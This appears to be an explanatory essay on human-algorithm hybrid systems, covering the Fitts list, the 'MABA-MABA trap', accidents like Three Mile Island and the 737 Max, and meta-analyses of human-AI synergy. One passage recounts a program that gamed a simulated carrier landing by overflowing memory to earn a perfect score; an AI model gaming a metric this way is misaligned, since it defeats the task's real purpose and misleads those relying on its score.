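# Human-machine hybrid systems: why pairing people with algorithms does not reliably yield the best of both

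## What is claimed when a person and an algorithm are called a hybrid system

A human-machine hybrid system is a person and an algorithm that together produce one decision or product, considered as a single system. Examples include a judge setting bail with an algorithm's risk estimate and a pilot flying with an autopilot. Engineers and psychologists have studied such pairs for more than seventy years, and legal scholars joined them as governments began to require that a person take part in automated decisions. All of them are interested in how the pair can perform quite differently from what separate tests of the person and the machine would suggest.

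A doctor in an emergency department must decide whether to admit a patient with chest pain. Software uses the patient's age, blood tests and heart tracing to calculate an 8 percent risk of a heart attack within the month. This is a *prediction*, an estimate of how likely an event is. Below it, the software displays the word "admit", which is a *recommendation*. A recommendation also requires someone to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose the hospital's managers consider a heart attack at home twenty times as bad as an admission, and suppose that admission would prevent it. Admitting the patient then has a certain harm of 1, while sending the patient home has an expected harm of 20 multiplied by the probability of a heart attack. The two are equal at a probability of 5 percent, so the software recommends admission above that threshold. Managers with other values could set the threshold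 above 8 percent, and the software would then recommend discharge for the same patient.

The software is *calibrated* if 8 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns an 8 percent risk go on to have a heart attack, and the same holds for every other percentage it assigns. Calibration alone does not help anyone choose between patients, because software that assigned every patient the hospital's average rate would be perfectly calibrated.

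Suppose the doctor knows that the blood marker behind the high score has been raised for years because of the patient's kidney disease, and that the software has no record of this. Relevant facts that the person knows but that are missing from the algorithm's data are *contextual information*. If the doctor sends the patient home because of this information, against the algorithm's recommendation, that is an *override*. The term is neutral and covers any departure from the recommendation, whether the doctor has spotted something real or is merely tired and short of beds.

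The doctor in this story is the *human in the loop*. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the phrase for a person who takes part in an individual decision that an algorithm also helps to make. Usually that person makes the final choice. The definition covers a lawyer who changes the settings of a document-search tool halfway through a search, and a commander who declines to attack a target that software has proposed. It also covers a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen, because it does not require the person to do the job well. This breadth is deliberate, since many of the rules the paper examines put people into decisions without checking that they can do anything useful there.

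They also think their own definition misleads. Somebody chose the data the algorithm learned from, and somebody in the hospital set the threshold at 5 percent, yet the definition counts neither as being in the loop. Whether a human is in the loop depends largely on what the task includes. In their example of an elevator, no human has been in the loop since elevator operators left if the task is only to move the car up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

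The usual reason for pairing a person with an algorithm is that a machine is consistent and a person has judgment, so the pair should have both. Collins, in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes a description from Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson's book *Machine, Platform, Crowd*, in which computers handle the arithmetic and records while people exercise intuition and judgment. McAfee and Brynjolfsson call this the "standard partnership" and add that it sometimes works badly. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, is more hopeful and holds that machines that assist people bring better results than people or machines working alone. Chess has given this view some support, since for a time teams of a human and a chess program played better than either humans or programs by themselves.

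### The list of 1951

The division of labour behind this hope goes back to two short lists in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a plan for research into what future air traffic control systems would need from their human operators. The Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body, paid for the plan in 1950. Ten psychologists wrote it, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor.

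In 1951, Paul Fitts and his colleagues judged that people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant piece, inductive reasoning, and judgment. They judged that machines surpassed people at responding fast, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction, calculation, and doing many things at once. Later engineers nicknamed the lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who took the lists literally could design any system by breaking the work into tasks, looking up each task, and assigning it to whichever party does it better.

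Fitts and colleagues were more cautious than the procedure implies. They qualified their list of human strengths by noting that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and they admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. A few pages from the lists, they also warned against an arrangement that many later designers adopted, in which a machine does the work and a person watches in case it fails. They thought people were poor at this because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and because a controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic in the minutes before it. A pilot who leans on the autopilot may also lose some skill at flying by hand. The psychologists advised having machines monitor people instead, as the railroads had done by leaving staff to move the trains and relying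 mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. They offered this as a hypothesis that needed testing, and the chairman of the committee that sponsored the work expected readers to dispute it.

Human-factors engineers, who design equipment around the abilities of the people using it, came to distrust the lists for several reasons. The most obvious is that the lists are out of date, since machine learning now routinely does inductive reasoning, which no machine could do in 1951. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects the deeper objections. Jordan pointed out in 1963 that once a designer describes a human task in terms that allow comparison with a machine, the designer has gone most of the way to designing a machine that can do it, so the method ends up removing the person. Fitts had made much the same point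 in 1962, and by then he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The most important complaint for hybrid systems is that automation transforms the work that remains, as Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. When a machine takes over a task, the people around it adapt their skills and routines, so they and their judgment are no longer the same as when the designer looked up "human judgment" in the list. Some twenty years earlier, Bainbridge (1983) had warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with the human operator that designers hoped to remove.

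de Winter and Dodou defend the list nonetheless. They treat it as a simple scientific theory of which tasks people hand to machines, and as such, they argue, it does well: designers do automate what machines do better, and routine work first. They add that the critics, with their talk of partnership and teamwork, give an engineer no explicit answer to whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong. That last charge is a serious one, and the claim about hybrid systems has to answer it. But the defence leaves Dekker and Woods untouched. A list can be right about who does each task better alone and still be a poor guide to what happens when the two work together. Even Jordan granted that the facts in all the versions of the list were correct.

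### The argument for treating the pair as one system

Crootof, Kaminski and Price brought this engineering dispute to lawyers and lawmakers. They disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms (Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good, while Crootof and Kaminski are warier), and they take no side on whether a person or a machine should make any given decision. Their argument concerns what happens once somebody has decided to use both. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

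1. People and algorithms each have known strengths and weaknesses.
2. When they work together, each changes how the other behaves.
3. So the pair makes errors that belong to the pair, and tests of each part alone will not reveal them.
4. So the pair needs tests and rules of its own.

Almost nobody disputes the opening premise that people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses, and the MABA-MABA approach starts from it too. Crootof and colleagues list the familiar ones. People can bend a rule when the case demands it and can cope with something they have never met, such as a kangaroo on the road at night. They are also inconsistent and prejudiced, and hunger can affect their judgment. Algorithms are fast, consistent and easy to copy, but they fail in odd ways. One program, meant to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier with the least possible force, used a force so large that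 it overflowed the simulator's memory and registered as tiny. The program earned a perfect score with landings that would have killed the pilot.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the person and the algorithm influence each other. A doctor who has read "8 percent" on a screen examines the heart tracing differently from one who has not, and people who rely on a machine for years may lose the skill that was the reason for keeping them. The doctor influences the software less directly. Her presence leaves its formula unchanged but affects what goes into it, since a physician often has to turn a patient's vague complaint into the medical terms that the software accepts. A person's presence can also affect how designers build the machine. Crootof and colleagues point out that a maker of self-driving cars has a reason to return control to the driver just before a crash, because courts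 tend to blame the person in the loop.

Some errors belong to the system because they involve both parties, such as a bungled handover or a misread display. This is a reason to test and regulate the person and the algorithm together, but its strength depends on how strongly the two influence each other. A pharmacist who adds up doses with a calculator is also half of a hybrid system, yet checking the pharmacist and the calculator separately is probably enough. Crootof and colleagues draw their examples of good regulation from railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and they concede that such heavy and costly rules may be less warranted where failures do not injure or kill.

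Policymakers who overlook all this fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the *MABA-MABA trap*. A legislator worries, with reason, that an algorithm cannot handle some kind of case that people handle well. The legislator therefore requires a person in the loop and assumes that the system now has the strengths of both and no new faults. Crootof and colleagues describe this as the "slap a human in it" approach. They explain that it appeals to policymakers because a person is something concrete that a law can require, and because the beliefs behind the rule are true but incomplete.

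The running example, a self-driving car, shows the problem with assigning each task to whichever partner is usually better at it. Self-driving cars follow the curve of a highway well but handle strange debris badly. People handle debris better, which suggests giving the driver control when it appears. But the belief that people are better at the unexpected is based on people who are awake, watching the road and already holding the wheel. A driver who is suddenly handed control may have had nothing to do for an hour and may have almost no time to react. In sixteen crashes that the American road-safety regulator identified, Tesla's Autopilot software gave up control less than one second before impact. A rule designed for the driver and the car together might require an early alert and enough time for the driver to assess the road before taking over.

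On this account, the trap is to infer that pairing a person with an algorithm yields the best of both. That criticism is compatible with keeping people in decisions, which a legislator may want for several reasons, some unrelated to accuracy. The objection is that careless rules give the person a job nobody could do, then make it easy to blame that person when something goes wrong. Such rules also draw attention away from other remedies, such as a better algorithm.

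### Three Mile Island and the 737 Max

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) blamed a series of "human, institutional, and mechanical failures".

Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room seemed to indicate that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The emergency pumps started automatically and worked as designed. But the operators had been trained to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a set level, and they feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency flow from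 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. Crootof and colleagues note that no instrument measured whether water still covered the reactor core. Meanwhile, more than a hundred alarms were sounding, and the operators had no means of telling the important ones from the rest.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. On that morning, the automatic equipment would have done better by itself than it did with the operators. This does not show that the operators were the defective part, because they acted on a false reading, as they had been trained to do. Nor would better people have been an easy cure, since operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, had interfered with the same pumps in the same circumstances eighteen months earlier. Little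 came of that incident because the reactor was running at 9 percent of its power and somebody shut off the leak after about twenty minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer and officials at the nuclear regulator knew of the danger, but neither organisation told the power companies.

The Boeing 737 Max is a harder case to classify. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system, known as MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Crootof and colleagues see more than a machine fault, because an airliner has pilots partly so that they can rescue it from its equipment, and these pilots were badly placed to do so. Boeing had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, so the training materials told pilots too little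 about it. The company had also considered, then dropped, a warning light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate, which would have told crews that the system existed. Fixing the software or properly informing the pilots would have improved the odds, but separate inspections of the code and the pilots' general competence could have missed how badly the two fitted together.

Returning to human control does not always prevent failures either. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* distrusted a new, error-prone navigation system and chose to run it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The indicator showing which station had control was in type too small for them to notice. The ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit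 another vessel, killing ten sailors.

People investigate accidents because something went wrong, so these three show that failures of the pair occur, but not how often. None of them involved a learning algorithm. They resemble the case of the doctor and the risk score in that a person acts on a machine's output with limited means of telling when it is false.

### Whether the claim says anything

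The claim that doctors and software together are more than the sum of their parts may seem like a truism, since the same could be said of a football team or a bicycle. If it is true of every system, we learn nothing from it about doctors and software in particular, and de Winter and Dodou's complaint about theories that nobody can refute would fully apply.

The claim escapes this because it makes a prediction that could turn out false: a pair can perform worse than its better member, and even worse than both. Suppose that in the emergency department we count only one kind of error, sending home a patient who then has a heart attack. Of every 100 patients who will have one, the software alone misses 10 and the doctor alone misses 20, and their misses are independent. If the doctor still examined everybody as before, and admitted each patient whom either of them had picked out, the pair would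 miss only a fifth of the software's 10, which is 2, though it would also admit more people who did not need it. The MABA-MABA approach expects this best-of-both result.

But seeing the software's score may change the doctor's judgment. A low score might reassure the doctor, who then catches only 2 of the 10 patients the software misses and sends the other 8 home. If the doctor also overrides 10 of the software's 90 correct warnings, the pair misses 18 patients, while the software alone would miss 10. If the doctor overrides 15 correct warnings, the pair misses 23, which is also more than the doctor would miss alone.

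These numbers are invented to make the claim precise. In every version, the software alone has 10 misses and the doctor alone has 20, but the pair has anywhere from 2 to 23. Predicting the pair's result requires knowing how often this doctor, using this screen, follows the software when it is wrong and overrules it when it is right, which cannot be learned by testing either one alone. The warning about the MABA-MABA trap would be much weaker if experiments found that pairs always did at least as well as their better member, and there would be little reason to test pairs if the separate scores reliably predicted the joint one. Checking this requires measuring the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together on the same set of cases.

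## Two measures of success, and what experiments find on average

Researchers can use those three scores (H for the person alone, A for the algorithm alone and P for the pair) to measure success in two ways. *Human augmentation* means that the pair performs better than the person alone (P > H). *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair performs better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone (P > max(H, A)).

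A pair can easily achieve augmentation without synergy. In the version of the emergency-department example where the pair missed 18 heart attacks, managers who compared that with the 20 the doctor missed alone would count two more patients caught and call the software a success. They could not tell from that comparison that the software alone, which missed 10, would have caught another eight.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) add a counterpart, *AI augmentation*, in which the pair beats the algorithm alone. Synergy then means achieving both kinds of augmentation.

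Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) was the first large synthesis of experiments that measured all three scores. In an earlier draft, they called augmentation a kind of "weak synergy". They changed the name after a reviewer pointed out that people also do better with Google, Word and Photoshop than without them. The reviewer argued that synergy ought to mean that both parties gain, whereas a strong AI gains nothing by improving a weak decision-maker's results (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour).

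### The effect size g

Experiments score performance in different units, such as percent correct, minutes taken or marks out of seven, so their results can't be averaged directly. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore convert every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose unaided radiologists average 70 percent correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of them score between 60 and 80. If radiologists with software average 75 percent, *g* is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. Hedges' version also includes a small correction, because the raw ratio runs too high in small samples. A negative *g* means that the pair did worse than whatever it is being compared with.

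By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these labels arbitrary and notes that an effect of 0.1 would matter greatly if it were a reliable fall in suicides. g can be easier to interpret as the chance that a randomly chosen aided person outscores a randomly chosen unaided one. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, that chance is Φ(g/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A g of zero gives 50 percent, and a g of 0.5 gives 64 percent.

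### The 2024 synthesis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and narrowed 5,126 papers to 74, which contained 106 experiments. Many of these experiments tested several versions of a system or scored it in several ways, so there were 370 effect sizes.

Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, so an aided person would outscore an unaided one about two times in three. But the pairs fell short of the better performer, person or AI, by 0.23. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone called this shortfall the team's most surprising finding, since many people would have expected the combination to do much better.

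The typical pair performed somewhere between its two members, unlike the doctor and the software in the worst version of the invented example, who did worse together than either did alone. On average, pairs were 1.14 ahead of the worse performer in each experiment and behind only the better one, which was the AI for 249 of the effects and the person for 121. This does not mean that AI alone beats AI plus a person. Pairs were 0.30 ahead of the AI alone on average, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero.

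The type of task made a difference. In decision tasks, where participants chose among set options or gave a number, pairs did worse than the better performer by 0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, pairs did better by 0.19. The difference between the two figures is statistically significant, but the creation figure alone is not, since it comes from only 34 effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work mixes parts that people do better, such as having an idea for a picture, with routine filling-in that an AI does at least as well. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually made the final choice.

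The relative strength of the two members made a larger difference. Pairs beat both members by 0.46 when the person alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed the person. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. Weighting these two figures by their number of effects gives −0.21, close to the published −0.23. If people had been stronger in 249 effects and the AI in 121, the same arithmetic would give +0.13, an average gain from pairing.

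Vaccaro and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this pattern. In more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at the task are also better at deciding when to trust it over themselves, while people who are worse cannot tell which of its answers are wrong and so override some correct ones. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a related problem they call the "dominance trap," in which people may stop correcting an algorithm that performs far better than they do.

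The way synergy is defined explains at least part of the pattern. When the person is the better performer, synergy and augmentation both compare the pair with the person alone, so any improvement from the AI counts as synergy. When the AI is better, its help must first close the whole gap between them. In the 2024 data, AI improved people's performance more where it was the stronger performer (by 0.74) than where it was the weaker (by 0.40), but its lead was so large that the pairs still fell well short of the AI alone. The same contrast could therefore appear even if strong and weak performers were equally good at judging when to trust a machine.

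### Fake reviews and woodpeckers

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The researchers paid American crowdworkers two dollars each to classify 30 items. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and others identified birds in photographs, choosing among ten species. Groups of about 25 people worked without AI, with an AI's answers, or with its answers plus short notes on where it tended to fail. The researchers used mock answers instead of a real AI's so they could fix its accuracy at 22 out of 30, or 73 percent, on every task, but they told participants it was 90 percent accurate.

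On the fake reviews, the AI alone scored 73 percent, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent, which is augmentation without synergy. On the birds, the AI alone scored 73 percent, people alone 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues say their hypothesis explains the difference. In their view, people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one (guessing would give 50 percent) also couldn't tell when to overrule the AI, but people who were good at identifying birds could.

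The details of the experiment only partly fit this reading. The joint scores of 69 and 90 percent match those of the groups that also saw notes about the AI's failures. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than unaided people on either task. The bird notes helped most with two similar kinds of woodpecker. Here people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI. Despite their skill with woodpeckers, they could not tell when to distrust the AI, so they accepted wrong answers that they were capable of correcting. People who also saw a note on how often the AI confused the two birds did better.

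The notes on the fake reviews gave participants nearly everything they needed for synergy. The AI was right about only 20 percent of the reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and the note on each one gave that figure. Because there were only two possible answers, reversing the AI's answer would have been right 80 percent of the time. The AI was also right about only 40 percent of very short reviews. A participant who reversed its answer on both types and followed it on the rest would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87 percent, without any skill at reading reviews. But participants did no better on the flagged reviews than people without the AI, and gained only by following the AI more often on the other reviews.

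Cabrera and colleagues also had a group of participants label satellite images. People working alone scored about 90 percent, a larger lead over the AI than they had on the birds, but neither the AI's answers nor the notes significantly changed their overall accuracy. The researchers point out that people this accurate had less room to improve. Under the hypothesis about trust, these participants should have been the best placed to benefit from the AI.

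### The 2026 update

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and had AI agents do nearly all the reviewing. The system looks for new papers on a schedule and recalculates its averages. The figures below are from 26 October 2026. It shares almost no papers with the 2024 analysis.

| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 update |
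|---|---|---|
| AI studied | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair against the person alone (g, with 95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effects |
| Pair against the better of the two (g, with 95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |

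The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that pairs are getting worse, because the two intervals overlap widely and the 2026 figure is −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The results also give no evidence that generative AI has closed the gap between the pair and its better member. The 2024 data had shown possible progress, with yearly averages for synergy rising from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. The update probably includes few experiments with the newest models, because it admits only peer-reviewed papers, which lag behind the technology.

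The researchers gave the agents 1,759 starting records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The system followed citations forwards and backwards from each paper that qualified and reached 15,495 records. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, built on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and copied out the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

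Human checking was light. The three authors reviewed a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a "sanity check". They also had a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.1, audit 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full texts, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. That is encouraging, but even if one paper in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would contain none about 4 percent of the time. The 2024 synthesis is more reassuring, because people did the same work by hand on different papers and found the same pattern.

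The two syntheses differ, however, on cases where people were stronger than the AI. In the 2024 synthesis, pairs clearly beat people alone in these cases, but in the 2026 synthesis they showed no clear gain. Augmentation and synergy are the same comparison when the person is stronger, so this synergy, one of the most hopeful findings of 2024, has not held up for generative AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2024 that explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and they suggested that researchers focus on other questions. In the update, pairs showed more augmentation when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in a thousand tries). The earlier synthesis had only four effects from systems that divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the update,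 some division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031).

Vaccaro and colleagues call these newer findings exploratory and did not correct for the number of features they tested. When researchers test many features, a p-value of 0.031 will sometimes occur by chance, so the link between divided labour and synergy is tentative but worth testing further. The finding on explanations is less likely to be due to chance but harder to interpret. If explanations merely persuade people to follow the AI more often, they will raise augmentation wherever the AI is stronger, without improving anyone's judgment. Only experiments that vary the explanation and hold everything else constant can separate persuasion from better judgment.

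### How much the averages can bear

The results behind these averages vary widely. I², a statistic meta-analysts often report, was 97.7 percent for synergy in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8 percent in the 2026 one. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) explains that I² is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than sampling error, and that it does not measure how far apart the results are. To measure that spread, *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta‐Analysis* (2026) recommends τ, the standard deviation of the true effects.

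In the 2024 synthesis, the variance of the true effects for synergy (τ²) was 1.19, so their standard deviation (τ) was about 1.09, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95 percent of them lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42 percent are above zero. The share in the raw counts is similar, with the pair outperforming its better member in 140 (44 percent) of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy. Synergy is therefore fairly common, and the average alone is of very little help in predicting whether a given doctor and a given program will achieve it.

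It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Of the 370 effects in the 2024 synthesis, 164 came from experiments with crowdworkers, and researchers mostly used tasks and screens they had designed themselves. In experiments like the one on fake reviews, the person and the AI judge the same text, so the person has no contextual information to add, unlike the doctor who knows about a patient's kidney disease. The synthesis also excludes any task that a person or an AI cannot do alone, because it requires a score for each working alone.

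Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether their pairs achieved synergy, and those 54 may be unusual. The averages for augmentation may be too high. In both syntheses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. The figures for synergy show no clear sign of this bias, which would in any case have raised them.

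A subtler problem is that the comparison is tilted against the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair with whichever of the person and the AI had the higher measured average in that experiment. A measured average is partly luck, so choosing the higher one afterwards tends to choose the luckier one. Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the largest of several measured averages will, on average, overestimate the largest true average, unless the best option is certain to have the highest measured average. Suppose the person, the AI and the pair all have a true accuracy of 75 percent, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. The better of the two solo scores will then average a little over 77 percent, so the pair will seem to lose by about two points although all three are equally good.

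This bias is too small to explain the main result. In an experiment with 25 people in each group, it would lower the pair's result by about 0.1 in g if the person and the AI were equally good, and by less if the groups were larger or the solo scores were further apart. Where the AI was stronger in the 2024 data, pairs were 0.74 ahead of the people and about 0.54 behind the AI, so the AI typically led the people by roughly 1.3 standard deviations. With a lead that size, the better performer is seldom misidentified by chance. The bias may make the overall −0.23 slightly more negative, but it cannot account for the −0.54. Researchers could avoid it by choosing the better performer on half of the data and measuring its performance on the other half, although van Hasselt shows that this method tends to err in the opposite direction.

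The more practical difficulty is that people have to choose an arrangement before the results are in. In the 2024 data, always using people alone would have been clearly worse than using pairs, and always using the AI alone would have been no better than pairs on average. To beat the pairs, a manager would have had to pick whichever of the person or the AI performed better each time. A trial could often show which one that is, and Michelle Vaccaro recommended randomized comparisons of all three arrangements when she spoke to MIT Sloan. She added that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

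### When augmentation is the right measure

Synergy is the natural standard when someone is free to use the person, the AI or both, because a pair that does worse than the AI alone takes longer and costs more to reach a worse answer. If the law requires a judge to decide on bail, the algorithm can't be used alone, so it is more useful to ask whether judges decide better with it than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values.

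The AI's solo score is still useful, because the difference between it and the pair's score shows how much performance is lost by keeping the person. A legislature may well accept that loss once it knows how large it is. Augmentation also doesn't show that the person contributes anything. Participants who copied all of the AI's answers about the hotel reviews would have scored 73 percent, an augmentation of 18 points.

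One of the reviewers for Nature Human Behaviour argued that people stay involved in bail decisions and radiology because of rare and serious errors, which a comparison of average performance does not capture. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the software alone makes 50 errors, of which 5 are missed heart attacks and 45 are needless admissions. The doctor and the software together make 60 errors, of which 1 is a missed heart attack and 59 are needless admissions. The software alone is more accurate, at 95 percent against 94. But if a needless admission counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed heart attack as 20, the software's errors add up to 145 units and the pair's to 79.

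In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed composite measures that weight each kind of error by how serious it is, and added that augmentation also suits such high-stakes settings. The weighting addresses the reviewer's point, but measuring augmentation alone does not, because a comparison of doctors with and without software misses the same rare errors if it counts only the percentage of correct decisions. Many of the experiments in the 2024 synthesis scored only overall accuracy, so they do not show whether the people in them would have prevented the few mistakes that matter most.

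## When a combination can be more accurate than its better member

Suppose a person and an algorithm each answer yes or no in the same 100 cases. The algorithm is right in 85, the person in 75, and both in 65. Those three numbers settle the rest:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 65 | 20 |
| Algorithm wrong | 10 | 5 |

With only two possible answers, the person and the algorithm agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 70 cases. They disagree in the other 30. If the person makes the final decision and lets agreed answers stand, the pair's score depends on how well the person chooses in those 30 cases. Always choosing correctly would give the pair 95 right answers. Tossing a coin would get about 15 of the 30 right, for a total of about 80, which is worse than using the algorithm alone. The algorithm is right in 20 of the 30, so the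 person must choose correctly more than 20 times for the pair to beat it.

A person and an algorithm can be more accurate together than the better of the two only if their errors don't fully overlap, which can't be determined from their individual scores. Suppose the person is right in 75 of 100 cases and the algorithm in 85. If the person is right only where the algorithm is also right, even perfect choice between their answers would score 85, the same as the algorithm alone. If they never err in the same case, perfect choice would score 100. The pair also needs some way of telling who is right when they disagree.

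Campagner and colleagues prove a version of this in terms of overrides. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person and the answers they agree on stand, the pair achieves synergy exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. In the example, each right override adds one correct case to the algorithm's 85, and each wrong one removes one. A person who made five overrides, four of them right, would bring the pair to 88.

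Their clinical data include real examples of the 100-case count. In one experiment, twelve radiologists judged knee lesions on MRI scans, then judged them again after seeing the output of a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. They disagreed in 507 judgments, and always choosing the correct answer in those would have raised the pair's accuracy to 95 percent. But the radiologists' final answers were right in only 248 of the 507, about the same as choosing at random, and the pair's overall accuracy was 77 percent.

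In another study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from video clips. Alone, they were right 77 percent of the time, and a real AI tool was right 73 percent of the time. Where the two disagreed, the endoscopists' unaided diagnoses were right 58 percent of the time, so they had to choose correctly more often than that to improve on their overall accuracy. With the tool's help, they chose correctly in 69 percent of these cases and were right 80 percent of the time overall.

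Pairs of doctors and AI were more accurate than either member alone in three of the seven data sets, and in all three the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors, who were wrong more often than right when they overrode it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2024 synthesis.

Even pairs that outperform both members can miss most of the possible gain. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed 65,840 answers that Bansal and colleagues had collected from 1,621 people. The participants judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems, some alone and others with an AI's advice and explanations. On average, the pairs were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but they achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between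 the person's answer and the AI's. Almost all of the gain they achieved came from people following the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who worked alone.

### Where different errors come from

A person and an algorithm can disagree usefully because they have different information or different abilities. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues call these information asymmetry and capability asymmetry in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025). Information asymmetry can favour the person, who may have contextual information, or the algorithm, as when a driver-assistance system has laser measurements of distance that the driver cannot see. Even with identical information, a person can learn a task from a few examples and draw on a lifetime's understanding of the world, while an algorithm may detect variations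 too small for anyone to notice.

Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in an experiment. In one, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants who saw its estimates also had a photograph of the house. In the other, people classified images with help from one of two AI models, one of which differed more from people in its abilities. Both kinds of difference increased the possible gain and the gain that pairs achieved, and both experiments produced synergy.

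Combining two estimates of a house price can also produce a new answer that is better than either. If the person's estimate is $300,000, the algorithm's is $340,000 and the house sells for $320,000, the average of the two matches the sale price. Hemmer and colleagues therefore distinguish this gain from that of picking the better answer in each case. Yes-or-no questions allow only the second kind of gain, because they have no third answer.

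A highly accurate algorithm may offer a particular person little, because that person may already know much of what it reports. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given the person's own. Someone who combined both sets of information perfectly would never be worse off for seeing the AI's advice. But the people in the model treat the advice as independent evidence, so a doctor who has already read a blood test counts it again when the software's score reflects the same test.

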